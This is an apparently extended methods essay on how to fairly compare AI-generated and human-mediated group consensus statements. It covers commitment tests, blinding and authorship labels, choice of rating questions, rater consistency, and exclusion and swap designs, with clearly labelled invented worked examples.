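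This statement would lose marks under the Agora rubric because it lacks a justification. Ravi and colleagues also worry that a policy with broad support may rest on incompatible reasons. That worry is reasonable, because reasons matter when a new question comes up. If the council asks whether the limit should apply at night, the member who cares about children may say no and the one who cares about noise may say yes. But their agreement on the original question is real, and the council knows what to do.

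This defence doesn't cover the vague example, which omits the outcome as well as the reasons. Sunstein also discusses people who agree on a broad principle but disagree about particular cases, as often happens with constitutional rights. That is closer to the vague example. Such principles can be valuable when a court or a later meeting will work out the cases, but they are less useful if the statement is the end of the process. Judging a statement fairly therefore requires knowing what the group wanted it for, and researchers should tell both writers whether to record the disagreement or resolve it.

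### A test of commitment

To measure how much a statement commits a group to, researchers can ask people on both sides what it would mean in practice. First, someone who hasn't seen either writer's statement reads the group's opinions and lists concrete policies that a council could adopt or reject. Then readers from outside the group, half of whom want lower speed limits and half of whom don't, read the statement and say whether it supports each policy, opposes it or leaves it open.

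Readers need the option to answer "leaves it open". If they could only say whether the statement supports a policy, both sides would answer "no" for every policy after reading "Road safety is important", and their perfect agreement would make an empty statement look clear.

For each policy, let $s_A$ and $o_A$ be the shares of readers on one side who answer "supports" and "opposes", and let $s_B$ and $o_B$ be the shares on the other side. If we pick one reader from each side at random, the chances that they give the same definite answer or opposite answers are

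$$\text{same} = s_A s_B + o_A o_B \qquad\qquad \text{opposite} = s_A o_B + o_A s_B$$

The first number, averaged over all the policies, gives a commitment score. The second, averaged the same way, shows how often the two sides believe they have agreed to opposite things. Each cell in this table of invented results gives the percentage of readers who answered "supports", then the percentage who answered "opposes". The rest answered "leaves it open".

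| Policy | Vague statement: readers for lower limits | Vague statement: readers against | Compromise: readers for lower limits | Compromise: readers against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph outside schools in school hours | 70 / 0 | 30 / 20 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| 20 mph on all residential streets | 60 / 0 | 10 / 50 | 0 / 80 | 0 / 90 |
| More speed cameras | 40 / 0 | 20 / 20 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 10 |

For the vague statement and the policy on schools, the chance of the same definite answer is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0 × 0.20 = 0.21, and the chance of opposite answers is 0.70 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.30 = 0.14. Across all three policies, the vague statement averages 0.12 for the same answer and 0.17 for opposite answers. On residential streets, most supporters of lower limits think they have won, and half of the opponents think the same. The compromise averages 0.51 for the same answer and less than 0.01 for opposite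 answers.

The compromise scores only about half the possible total because it doesn't mention cameras. With a different list of policies, it could have scored much higher or lower. The list should therefore come from the members' opinions, and the same list should be used to score both writers' statements.

The fair record would probably score close to zero on both measures, since readers on either side can see that the group hasn't settled anything. "Road safety is important" probably would too. To tell the two apart, evaluators need to check separately whether each statement reports the members' opinions accurately. A low commitment score is a fault only if the group's task was to decide something.

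### Comparing AI and human statements

To apply the test to a comparison like the 2024 experiment, researchers would score both statements for every question, using different readers for each statement and not telling them who wrote it. Even with only one reader from each side per statement, each writer's average over 300 statements would have a margin of error of at most about six percentage points, assuming the statements are independent. The score for any single statement would be very rough. The two writers together would require 1,200 readings.

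Suppose the AI's statements average 0.30 for commitment and the mediators' average 0.45 (both scores are invented), and the AI wins 56% of the group members' judgements. Part of its lead could then come from committing the groups to less. If the scores were reversed, the AI would have won while committing the groups to more, and its result would be more impressive than the win rate alone suggests.

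Adjusting the win rate for commitment with a regression has the same weakness as adjusting it for length, because groups that are hard to reconcile may get vaguer statements and also like them less. An experiment would give a clearer answer. An editor could replace one definite commitment in each statement with a vague phrase of about the same length, such as changing "20 mph outside schools" to "suitable limits near schools". Each member would see one of the two versions, chosen at random. If the edited versions got higher endorsement, the difference would be a rough estimate of how much approval a writer gains by dropping one commitment.

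Researchers could then check whether the AI's statements contain fewer commitments than the mediators'. Suppose dropping a commitment raises endorsement by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and the AI's statements contain one fewer commitment on average. (Both figures are invented.) Vagueness would then account for about 0.2 points of the AI's lead. If dropping a commitment lowered endorsement instead, vagueness would be reducing the AI's lead, and a version that took clearer positions might win by more.

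## Keeping raters from knowing who wrote what

A group member may like a statement less after learning that an AI wrote it, or more after learning that a neighbour did. Blinding means keeping raters from knowing whether a person or an AI wrote each statement. Removing the names is easy, but raters can still guess from the style, and the guess may affect their ratings as a label would.

### Which way knowing the author could push

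Raters may mark down anything they think a machine wrote. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (*It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, 2024) cite earlier research that found lower ratings for AI-generated emails, translations, news articles and Airbnb profiles. They also cite evidence that people object more to algorithms in moral decisions and in tasks that seem subjective. Many public policy questions involve moral decisions and seem subjective. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some people may reject on principle the idea of a computer generating political ideas.

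Other people may trust a machine more because it has no stake in the outcome. In a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore, which Harasta and colleagues cite, people preferred an algorithm's advice to one person's when they believed the algorithm's advice combined estimates from many people. A consensus machine is easy to describe in similar terms.

Loyalty could affect ratings when the mediator belongs to the group, as in the 2024 experiment. Members might want a fellow participant to do well, especially if they know about the bonus. But they might also suspect the mediator of favoring a personal view. The different effects could cancel out or add up, so only an experiment can show their combined direction.

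### What the 2024 participants knew

Tessler and colleagues write that participants knew an algorithm had generated the group statements, but this describes the general procedure, in which every group statement came from the machine. In the experiment with human mediators, a person wrote one statement in each pair. The article's main text does not make clear whether group members knew this, whether they knew that the person was in their group, or whether the statements carried labels. It also does not make clear what the 155 outside raters knew.

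This makes the 56% win rate harder to interpret. If members recognised the machine's statements and distrusted them, the text was better than the figure suggests. If they trusted the machine to be impartial, some of its lead came from its reputation.

### The same text under different labels

Harasta and colleagues varied the label and kept the text the same. Without using AI, they wrote two versions of a one-page acknowledgement of debt, one about 200 words long and the other about 250. They then marked each version, at the top and bottom of the page, as either AI-generated or human-crafted. Of the 75 lawyers and law students in Czechia who completed the survey, 39 saw the short version labelled as AI-generated and the long one as human-crafted. The other 36 saw the labels the other way round. Their average scores for correctness, from 1 to 5, were:

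| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as human-crafted | 4.50 | 4.87 |
| Labelled as AI-generated | 4.00 | 4.44 |

The long version led by 0.87 points when labelled as human-written and trailed by 0.06 when labelled as AI-written. Averaging 0.87 and −0.06 gives the effect of the text, about 0.40 points in favour of the long version. Half the difference between them gives the effect of the label, about 0.47 points in favour of the human one. Telling lawyers that a person had written the document therefore raised its score slightly more than adding fifty words of detail did.

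Both estimates have weaknesses. The short version contained a deliberate grammatical mistake, so its lower scores may not be due to length alone. Both groups also scored the document labelled as AI-generated first, so any tendency to score the second document higher would look like a preference for human authors. Randomizing the order would have separated the two effects.

The participants' comments suggest that labels can most affect judgements that have no strict criteria. Nobody criticised either version for failing to meet the legal requirements, whatever its label. Participants mostly criticised qualities that are less clearly defined, such as wording and coherence. One thought a paragraph seemed "artificial" even though it contained the same information as the human-written document. There are also no strict criteria for whether a consensus statement is fair or well argued, so labels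 might affect those judgements at least as much.

### A preference that survived people's guesses

In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) showed 275 people in Australia two short summaries of the same simulated medical consultation, one by GPT-4 and one by a practising doctor, without saying which was which. 71% would rather receive GPT-4's summary, and 62% found it more empathetic. When asked which summary the AI had written, 54% chose correctly, which is too close to half to rule out guessing. GPT-4's summary was more popular both among people who thought the AI had written it and among those who thought the doctor had.

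Raters can apparently favor a well-written text despite suspicions about its author, but the result doesn't show that those suspicions had no effect. Zhou and colleagues don't give separate percentages for people who guessed right and people who guessed wrong, and the totals are consistent with a large difference between them. Of the 275 people, 195 thought GPT-4's summary captured the key issues better. That could be 71% of each group, or 51% of those who guessed right (76 of 148) and 94% of those who guessed wrong (119 of 127).

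The study also relies on a single pair of texts, and everyone saw GPT-4's first. The doctor's summary misspells the carer's name and leaves out a word, so people may have preferred GPT-4's because it was tidier. A patient reading a summary also doesn't have the same stake as a group member whose opinion the text is supposed to include.

### How style gives authors away

How well people recognise AI writing seems to depend heavily on the particular texts. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, asked 252 people in the UK whether replies to health questions came from a medical professional on Reddit or from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Each person judged three replies, all about diabetes or all about back pain. People averaged 1.42 correct answers for diabetes and 2.02 for back pain, compared with the 1.5 expected from guessing. Neither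 experience of the condition nor a short training exercise on the signs of AI writing made a detectable difference to accuracy.

Participants looked for emotion, personal detail and an informal tone as signs of a human author. In comments on GPT-3.5's replies, 29 people mentioned emotion in the diabetes advice and only one in the back pain advice. The back pain replies more often seemed formal, generic or repetitive. When asked how to make a reply sound more human, one participant wrote, "Lose the vagueness, waffle and arse-covering". There were only three questions per condition, so the difference may come from the particular questions rather than the conditions.

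That participant's description could also fit a heavily hedged consensus statement. Members might also recognise a machine by its length or its even-handed tone, and a human mediator by a typing error or a statement that leans to one side. A group that judges four pairs, as in the 2024 experiment, has time to notice a pattern. Both studies used old models, so their accuracy figures may not apply to current ones.

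Direct comparisons may also increase suspicion. Shulman and colleagues describe an earlier study of user profiles in an online marketplace, in which people distrusted profiles they suspected an AI had written, but only when those profiles appeared alongside human-written ones. When raters compare an AI with human mediators, every pair contains one AI-written and one human-written statement.

### Hiding authorship in practice

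Researchers can label the texts "Statement 1" and "Statement 2" and randomise their order separately for each member and question. Both should appear as plain paragraphs in the same typeface, without headings, bold text or lists. Researchers also have to remove phrases typical of chatbots. Shulman and colleagues, for example, removed disclaimers that the model was not a doctor.

Spelling mistakes are harder to deal with, because correcting them removes a sign that a person wrote the statement but also improves the statement. Running the same spelling check on both statements is a reasonable compromise, provided the researchers report how many corrections each one needed. Rewriting both statements in a common style hides more clues about who wrote them, but it could change what they commit the group to.

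The instructions should give members the same information about both statements, for example that a person or a computer program may have written either. It helps to include some pairs with two machine statements and some with two human ones, because otherwise a member who recognises one author can infer the other. To rule out loyalty to a fellow member, mediators can write for groups they don't belong to, but the experiment would then no longer test a group that gives the task to one of its own members.

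After the final rating, members can look at each pair again and say who they think wrote each statement, how sure they are and what cues they relied on. Asking after every question would encourage them to look for the AI-written statement in the next pair. Researchers should report how often the guesses were right, and they can use those cues to hide authorship better in later studies.

### Why sorting results by guess can mislead

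Members may guess which statement the machine wrote based on which one they liked, so comparing the machine's win rate between members who guessed right and those who guessed wrong can be misleading. Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients who feel better tend to assume they received the drug and not the placebo.

Suppose members make 1,000 judgements and prefer the machine's statement in 560 of them. They can't recognise its style, and authorship has no effect on their preferences. Most of them assume that people write better than machines, so in 70% of cases they guess that the AI wrote the statement they liked less. These invented figures produce the following results:

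| | Preferred the machine's statement | Preferred the mediator's statement | Machine's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed right | 168 | 308 | 35% |
| Guessed wrong | 392 | 132 | 75% |

The table seems to show that members penalise the machine's statements when they recognise them, although nobody in the example recognised or penalised them. If members assumed instead that machines write better, the two win rates would swap, and members would seem to favour the machine's statements when they recognised them. Overall accuracy is much less misleading. Only 47.6% of the guesses were right, which correctly suggests that members couldn't identify the author.

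Excluding everyone who guessed right would make the problem worse by raising the machine's win rate from 56% to 75%. Asking members to guess before they rate would stop the ratings from influencing their guesses, but they would then be thinking about authorship while rating the statements.

### Adding true and swapped labels

Random labels avoid this problem because chance, and not the member's opinion of the text, determines what each member is led to believe. Researchers can divide groups among three conditions: no labels, true labels and swapped labels, in which the machine's statement appears as the mediator's and the mediator's as the machine's. Let $p_T$ be the win rate of the machine's text with true labels and $p_S$ its win rate with swapped ones. On the log-odds scale, the effects of the text and of the AI label are

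$$\text{text} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} + \ln\frac{p_S}{1-p_S}\right) \qquad \text{label} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} - \ln\frac{p_S}{1-p_S}\right)$$

Suppose raters prefer the machine's text in 50% of judgements when the labels are true and 62% when they are swapped (both figures are invented). The log-odds are 0 and 0.49. Their average, about 0.24, is the effect of the text itself, equivalent to a win rate of 56%. The true labels have an effect of about −0.24, which cancels that advantage.

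The condition without labels then gives some idea of whether members can tell the author from the style. A win rate of 56% would suggest that members either didn't recognise the machine's statements or didn't mind that a machine wrote them. A rate of 53%, about halfway towards the figure for true labels, would suggest that some members recognised the machine's statements and marked them down.

A study needs about 265 independent judgements in each condition to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 50% versus 62%, and about 1,070 to detect a difference of 53% versus 59%. To measure loyalty as well, researchers could describe the human author to some groups as a member of their own group and to others as an outsider.

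Swapped labels work only if members believe them. Members are unlikely to believe that a machine wrote a statement full of typing errors, and their disbelief would make the label's effect look smaller than it is. False labels also deceive participants, so researchers need ethical approval and should explain the deception afterwards. Researchers shouldn't use false labels in a real citizens' assembly, where people may act on what they read.

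A council that used such a system would presumably tell residents about it, so the result with true labels is the most relevant one for the council. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues warned that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of their output. In the Australian survey, 42% of participants agreed that suspecting AI authorship would lower their trust in a medical summary, although most preferred the AI's summary when they saw it unlabelled. In the invented example, the machine writes the more popular statements but has no advantage once residents know which ones it wrote.

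## What raters are asked, and who the raters are

Even when raters don't know who wrote the statements, whether they rate the AI's or the human's higher can depend on the question they are asked. Suppose a group member who wants lower speed limits reads two unlabelled statements. One supports lower limits in clumsy prose, and the other defends the present limits in a clear, well-organised paragraph. She would probably agree more with the clumsy statement but rate the clear one higher for quality. If asked which summarised the group's opinions more fairly, she could only guess, because she has read only her own.

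### The questions in use

Tessler and colleagues asked group members for two ratings and a ranking. For endorsement, members answered "do you personally agree with this statement?" For quality, they judged the argument regardless of their own opinion. They ranked the statements by how much they agreed with each, so the 56% win rate is meant to show which statement people agreed with more, not which they liked better as writing.

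In 2022, Bakker and colleagues instead asked participants about the general writing quality of each statement and told them that a good statement is clear and coherent and justifies its position. A statement that fairly records a disagreement has no position of its own to justify, so participants who followed these instructions closely might have marked it down.

| Question | What it can detect | What it can miss |
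|---|---|---|
| Do you personally agree with this? | Whether members accept the content | Whether other members' views are missing |
| How good is this, whatever your opinion? | Better writing or argument | Whether anyone in the group accepts it |
| Which do you agree with more? | Small differences between two acceptable statements | Whether either statement is acceptable |
| Is this a fair summary of the opinions? | Omissions and a lack of balance | Whether members recognise their own views in it |
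| Does this include the minority view? | Silence about dissent | Whether it gives the minority's reasons correctly |

Nobody can answer the last two questions from the statement alone. Ravi and colleagues include a prompt that asks a language model to score a consensus statement from 0 to 100 on clarity, coherence, use of evidence, specificity and balance. The prompt includes the statement but not the opinions behind it, so a well-written statement that left out the opinions of two of five members could still score highly.

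According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, critics of AI mediation often argue that participants must be able to trace and contest how a statement represents them, as well as endorse it. Researchers could test this by asking each participant to underline the words that express their view. A participant who agrees with the statement but underlines nothing may be endorsing someone else's opinion.

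### Seven-point scales and odds ratios

Bakker and colleagues' scales run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and from "terrible quality" to "excellent quality". Averaging such ratings treats the step from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", although people may not use the scale that way. An ordinal model relies only on the order of the answers:

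$$\ln\frac{P(\text{rating above } k)}{P(\text{rating at or below } k)} = \beta x - \theta_k$$

Here $x$ is 1 for the machine's statements and 0 for the human ones. Each $\theta_k$ is a threshold between two neighbouring answers, and the model estimates all six from the data. The coefficient $\beta$ is the difference between the writers, and $e^\beta$ is the odds ratio.

Suppose 60% of the ratings of human statements were "agree" or better. The odds are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. The 2024 odds ratio for endorsement, 1.36, raises the odds to 2.04, which is a share of about 67%. Agreement is then about 12% more likely, not 36%. The odds ratio for quality, 1.54, would raise a 60% share to about 70%. An odds ratio of 1.36 adds fewer percentage points when the starting share is closer to 0% or 100%. It would raise 20% to 25%, and 90% to 92%.

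The model assumes that one odds ratio applies at every point on the scale, which can hide a pattern that matters to a group. In an invented example, 20% of ratings of the human statements are "disagree", 60% are "agree" and 20% are "strongly agree", compared with 30%, 20% and 50% for the machine's statements. The machine's odds ratio is 4 for getting a "strongly agree" but only 0.58 for getting at least an "agree", because its statements draw more strong agreement and also more disagreement. A single ratio would combine these opposite effects, so researchers should also publish the share of ratings at each point.

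A ceiling effect occurs when ratings are already so high that a better statement can hardly raise them. In the 2022 study, about half of the questions on familiar topics, and 63% of those on unfamiliar ones, did not divide the group at all. Bakker and colleagues suspect that their participants were so alike that agreement was high from the start, which may be why their model's advantage was clearest at the top of the scale. Asking participants for their positions beforehand, as they did, lets researchers report results for divisive questions separately.

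Rankings can distinguish two statements that both receive a 7, but they don't show how large the difference is. Researchers can also derive a win rate from ratings, but they have to decide how to count ties. Bakker and colleagues left ties out when they compared versions of their model. If a machine won 36 of 100 comparisons, lost 24 and tied 40, its win rate would be 60% without the ties and 56% with each tie counted as half a win. Its statement would have been rated higher in only 36% of all comparisons.

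### How one impression affects other answers

People who like a text may rate it highly on everything, including qualities they have hardly considered. Bakker and colleagues could not rule this out, and admitted that they did not know exactly why people preferred their model's statements. The statements also received more "excellent quality" ratings than the baselines, but people may have called a statement excellent because it supported their position. Bakker and colleagues warned that using quality as a proxy for agreement could give confident or authoritative users more influence over the consensus. Such ratings would also affect training, because the drafting model learned from statements with high quality ratings.

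The task's layout may have encouraged participants to confuse agreement with quality, because they chose both ratings from menus on the same screen, with their own opinion displayed as a reminder. They did not treat the questions as identical, though, since leaving out a member's opinion lowered that member's agreement rating without clearly affecting their quality rating.

Asking more specific questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), about 54% of evaluators preferred a human-written text to an AI-written one, about 25% preferred the AI's text, and about 20% were critical of both. People who preferred the human text described it as coherent and logical, although the researchers judged that it wandered off topic and lacked reasoning. People who thought the AI's text was at least as good didn't notice that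 it contained made-up evidence. Evaluators may have missed a text's faults because they liked it, or liked it because they had missed its faults. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and it used only one text of each kind.

Long questionnaires may make such spillover worse. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), each reader rated ten paragraphs on 29 dimensions, from the writer's political opinion and personality to the quality of the writing. A reader who tires while giving 290 answers might start repeating a general impression.

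Researchers can give different questions to different raters, so that nobody's answer about clarity affects their answer about fairness. Good prose could still influence the fairness ratings directly. To test for this, researchers can ask the fair-summary question about plain and polished versions of the same statement. If the polished version scores higher, at least part of its rating reflects style.

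### Group members and outside raters

Group members know what they meant, including what they didn't write down, and whether they would endorse a statement. Third-party raters can read all the opinions and notice if a statement leaves one out. Bakker and colleagues criticise earlier research on summarising opinions for relying on outsiders to judge whether a summary made sense, without asking the people who wrote the opinions.

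Suppose four members want a 20 mph limit and the fifth, a delivery driver, objects that slower roads would mean longer shifts for the same pay. The statement supports 20 mph and "recognises the concerns of motorists". The other four members endorse it, unaware that anyone mentioned pay. An outsider may count the driver's view as included because the statement mentions motorists. Only the driver can say with authority that it misses the point. To judge whether the other four got better treatment, a rater would have to read all five opinions.

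The raters in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* judged how well a summary of other people's opinions represented their own, which places them somewhere between members of the group and outsiders. A low score could mean that the model had left out a view like theirs or that nobody in the original sample held one.

The same study shows that a question about "the minority view" needs to define that term. On two questions, the researchers compared people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' with people whose opinions a program had flagged as unusual. The two sets overlapped by less than ten percent. In a group split three to two over a policy, raters can easily identify the minority. But if all five support the policy and one has an unusual reason, some raters will look for that reason in the statement and others won't.

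### The 2024 third-party results

In the 2024 experiment, each statement was judged by five of the 155 outside raters. A positive coefficient in this table means the machine's statements received higher ratings than the human mediators'.

| What raters judged | Coefficient | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and informative | 0.449 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| Illogical | −0.26 | 0.11 | 0.022 |
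| Captures the majority's perspective | 0.225 | 0.11 | 0.037 |
| Represents the writer's own opinion | −0.226 | 0.10 | 0.028 |
| Fair summary of the opinions | no significant difference | | |
| Includes the minority view | no significant difference | | |
| Polarising | no significant difference | | |

Tessler and colleagues say they used ordinal models for ratings on such scales, so these coefficients are presumably log odds ratios. If so, 0.449 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.57 and 0.225 to one of 1.25. If half of the human statements' ratings were above some point on the scale, about 61% of the machine statements' ratings would be above it under the first coefficient, and about 56% under the second.

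The evidence is strongest for clarity and informativeness. Raters judged nine dimensions, and testing that many makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, which only the first row of the table achieves. The other differences may still be real, because nine independent tests with no true differences would produce only about half a false positive on average. But the ratings may not be independent, since a rater who found a statement clear may also have been inclined to call it logical and in line with the majority view.

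### What "perceived fairness" could mean

In the article's one-page summary, Tessler and colleagues write that external judges rated the machine's statements higher for "quality, clarity, informativeness, and perceived fairness". But those judges' ratings of whether each statement fairly summarized the opinions did not differ significantly between the machine's and the humans' statements.

"Perceived fairness" most likely refers to impartiality. Outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely to represent the writer's own opinion, and people often call a chair fair for not pushing a personal view. The abstract also uses the word "unbiased", and in 2026 Tessler and colleagues wrote that people had perceived the machine's statements as "more impartial". The phrase could also refer to another rating, since a figure in the article covers nine dimensions and the main text describes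 results for only eight.

Impartiality and fair coverage are different qualities. A writer with no opinion on speed limits can still leave out the delivery driver's view, and strong opinions don't have to stop a writer from reporting everyone's views accurately. Tessler and colleagues also call the machine fair because every member's predicted vote counts equally in its simulated election, but that describes its design and doesn't compare it with human mediators.

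The abstract attributes the ratings for clarity and informativeness to the study's 5,734 participants, but the article attributes them to the 155 outside raters. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) repeats that the machine's statements scored higher on "fairness" but omits the word "perceived". It also describes all 5,734 people as a representative sample, although the demographically representative sample was the 200 people whom Tessler and colleagues recruited for a virtual citizens' assembly. The outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more impartial, but not detectably fairer as summaries.

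### When no difference was found

The machine could have been somewhat fairer or somewhat less fair than the mediators without the experiment detecting it, so the result on fair summary doesn't show that they were equally fair. Tessler and colleagues give no estimate for this result in the main text. If its standard error was 0.11, like those for two of the other ratings, a true difference of 0.2 would fail to reach significance more than half the time. That difference is nearly as large as the one for capturing the majority's perspective.

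An equivalence test could provide evidence that two writers are about equally fair. Before collecting data, researchers choose the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They might choose 0.2 on the log-odds scale, which would raise a share of 50% to 55%. After collecting the data, they calculate a 90% interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2, they can conclude that any difference is probably too small to matter. If the interval includes zero but extends past either limit, the result is inconclusive.

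With a standard error of 0.11, the interval would extend 0.18 on either side of the estimate, so the test would succeed only if the estimate were within 0.02 of zero. Even if the writers were equally fair, that would happen only about 14% of the time. An 80% chance of success would require a standard error of about 0.07, which would take about two and a half times as much data. The choice of limit is also a value judgement. People who expect to be in the minority may want a much stricter limit for the question about including minority views.

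### Checking whether raters are consistent

Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice, in a different random order each time. They measured each person's consistency with Cohen's kappa, which compares the disagreement between the two sets of ratings with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average gap between the two ratings}}{\text{average gap expected by chance}}$$

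A person who gives identical ratings both times scores 1, and one who answers at random scores about 0. In this version, changing a rating from 5 to 2 counts three times as much as changing it from 5 to 6. Participants in the early data fell into two clusters, one consistent and one not, with a dividing line near 0.6. Bakker and colleagues excluded everyone below that line, which left 1,164 of 1,687 participants (69%) in the evaluation data.

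This check removes people who click at random, but it can also remove careful people who agree with nearly everything. Suppose someone rates twenty statements twice, each time giving nineteen a 6 and one a 7, but gives the 7 to a different statement the second time. Eighteen of the twenty ratings are identical and the other two differ by one point, yet kappa is about −0.05, because chance alone would produce almost the same agreement. Researchers should report results with and without the excluded participants. Consistency also doesn't show that someone is judging the right thing, since a person who always gives long statements a 7 would pass.

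Disagreement among members about whether they endorse a statement is part of the result, but if outsiders who have read the same opinions disagree about whether a statement includes the minority view, the question may be vague or the raters careless. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), three people judged whether each of 108 messages from a discussion was relevant. All three agreed on 84.3%, but a multi-rater kappa was only 0.553. Raw agreement can look high simply because most messages belong to the same category.

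Averaging over several raters helps, but by how much depends on how well they agree. If the ratings of any two people have a correlation of $r$, the reliability of an average over $n$ people is

$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.3 for clarity and 0.1 for fair summary (invented figures). With five raters per statement, as in 2024, reliability would be 0.68 for clarity and 0.36 for fair summary. A real difference in fairness would then be harder to detect than an equally large difference in clarity, so the pattern of the 2024 results could partly reflect which questions are easier to answer. Publishing the agreement between raters on each question would help readers judge how much this matters.

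### Many ratings of the same writers

Ratings that share a group or a writer contain less information than the same number of independent ones. In the 2024 experiment, up to twenty judgements depended on each mediator, and one who wrote badly would have affected all twenty. A standard correction divides the number of judgements by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of judgements per mediator and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With an invented correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1.95, and 1,500 judgements are worth about 770 independent ones. The actual loss may have been larger. The interval that Tessler and colleagues report for the machine's chance of winning is about as wide as one would expect from 600 independent judgements.

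The mixed-effects model in the 2022 study allowed for differences between participants, both in how generously they rated statements overall and in how much they favoured one version of the system over another. It allowed for the same two kinds of difference between questions. A comparison with human mediators should also allow for differences between the mediators. Otherwise, the analysis may treat many ratings of a few mediators' statements as strong evidence about mediators in general.

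Adding more raters can't make up for having too few texts. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 71% of people thought GPT-4's medical summary captured the key issues better than the doctor's. The margin of error is about five percentage points, but the result applies only to those two summaries. Another thousand raters would narrow the margin without showing how GPT-4 compares with other doctors, or even with the same doctor on another day. When the total number of ratings is fixed, researchers will usually learn more about the average difference between AI and human writers by collecting a few ratings for each of many statements, with the human statements written by as many people as they can recruit.

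## Measures that separate agreement from liking the text

A member who enjoys reading a statement may report agreeing with it more than they really do. To find out how much this matters, researchers can change how well a statement fits its readers' views while keeping the prose the same. They can also measure things that good prose can't easily improve.

### Leaving out a member's opinion

An exclusion test compares ratings by members whose opinions went into a statement with ratings by members whose opinions the writer never saw. Bakker and colleagues ran one in 2022. In some rounds, their model wrote from only three or four of a group's five opinions, and nobody told the members. All five then rated the statement, and the researchers compared the median ratings of included and excluded members for each statement. Excluded members' endorsement was 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale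 (interval 0.21 to 0.73), but their quality ratings were only 0.10 points lower (interval −0.05 to 0.25).

This is good evidence that the model tailored its statements to the group. All five members rated the same text, so its fluency alone can't explain why some agreed with it less. The left-out members are also unlikely to have just been harsher raters, because harsh raters would probably have given lower quality ratings too. Endorsement dropped significantly more than the quality ratings did (p = 0.0036).

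The 0.47-point drop probably understates the tailoring, since a left-out member often agrees with someone whose opinion the model did see. In about half the rounds, the whole group started on the same side. If leaving someone out made no difference in those rounds, the average drop in the others would have been about 0.94 points. But some members may have given higher ratings because they recognised their own phrases. Researchers could check this by paraphrasing every opinion before the model reads it.

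But the test doesn't show that tailoring explains why people prefer the AI's statements to human ones. It covered only the model, and a human mediator who reads the opinions will presumably tailor a statement to them too. These invented average ratings show how both could be true:

| | AI's statements | Mediators' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Members whose opinions the writer saw | 5.20 | 5.00 |
| Members whose opinions the writer did not see | 4.73 | 4.53 |

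The 2022 drop is 0.47 points for both writers, so both tailor equally well. The AI's 0.20-point lead in each row must come from something other than tailoring, such as better prose or more moderate positions.

To run the test on both writers, researchers would give the mediator and the AI the same four opinions and have all five members rate both statements. Over five questions, each member could be the one left out once. With as much data for each writer as the 2022 test had, a study would have about a 70% chance of detecting the difference if the AI's drop were 0.47 and the mediators' were zero. Distinguishing drops of 0.47 and 0.27 with the conventional 80% chance would take about seven times as much data for each writer. (Both estimates treat the two drops as independent.)

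### Swapping statements between groups

In a swap, a second group that has discussed the same question also rates the statement. Suppose four of five members of the first group want lower speed limits, and four of five members of the second don't. A statement that fits the first group's views should get noticeably lower ratings from the second, while a statement that people like mainly for its prose should get about the same ratings from both.

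Let $H$ be a writer's average endorsement from the groups the statements were for, and $A$ the average from the other groups. The AI's lead then splits into two parts:

$$H_{AI} - H_{hum} = (A_{AI} - A_{hum}) + \big[(H_{AI} - A_{AI}) - (H_{hum} - A_{hum})\big]$$

The AI's lead over the mediators has two parts. The first is the lead that remains among people whose opinions neither writer saw. The second is how much more the AI gains than the mediators do from writing for a particular group. In an invented example, the AI's statements average 5.3 in the groups they were written for and 4.8 in other groups, while the mediators' statements average 5.0 and 4.7. The AI's lead of 0.3 then consists of 0.1 that remains in the other groups and 0.2 from better tailoring.

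The lead among people the writer knew nothing about may not be entirely due to style, because a sensible proposal can also appeal to them. A vague proposal can too, so a swap should be combined with the test of commitment. Rewriting each statement in both a plain and a polished style would show how much of the remaining lead comes from the prose.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) report something similar to a swap in *Generative Social Choice*, which came before Boehmer and colleagues' paper of the same name. They had people rate five statements about abortion, and each group rated its own statement higher than the others. The 20 people in the group with the anti-abortion statement were very critical of three statements that supported abortion rights. But the researchers formed the groups by matching people to statements, which partly explains the higher ratings. In a proper swap, the groups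 exist before anyone writes for them. People in every group also gave the three abortion-rights statements similar ratings because they were so alike. A swap would fail for the same reason if the two groups had nearly the same opinions.

There are already enough machine-written statements for part of such a study. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) collects the Habermas Machine's statements from many groups on eight topics, with about 70 entries per topic. Human mediators would still need to write statements on the same questions, and new groups would need to rate both sets of statements.

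### Placing statements between the two sides

The minority weights in the 2024 article don't depend on anyone's rating of the statement. To place texts between the two sides, Tessler and colleagues used a program called Sentence-T5, which turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, known as an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question they embedded a sentence that agrees ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and one that disagrees, and drew a line between them. On a scale where the disagreeing sentence is at 0 and the agreeing one at 1, the position of a text with embedding $x$ is

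$$\text{position}(x) = \frac{(x - d)\cdot(a - d)}{|a - d|^2}$$

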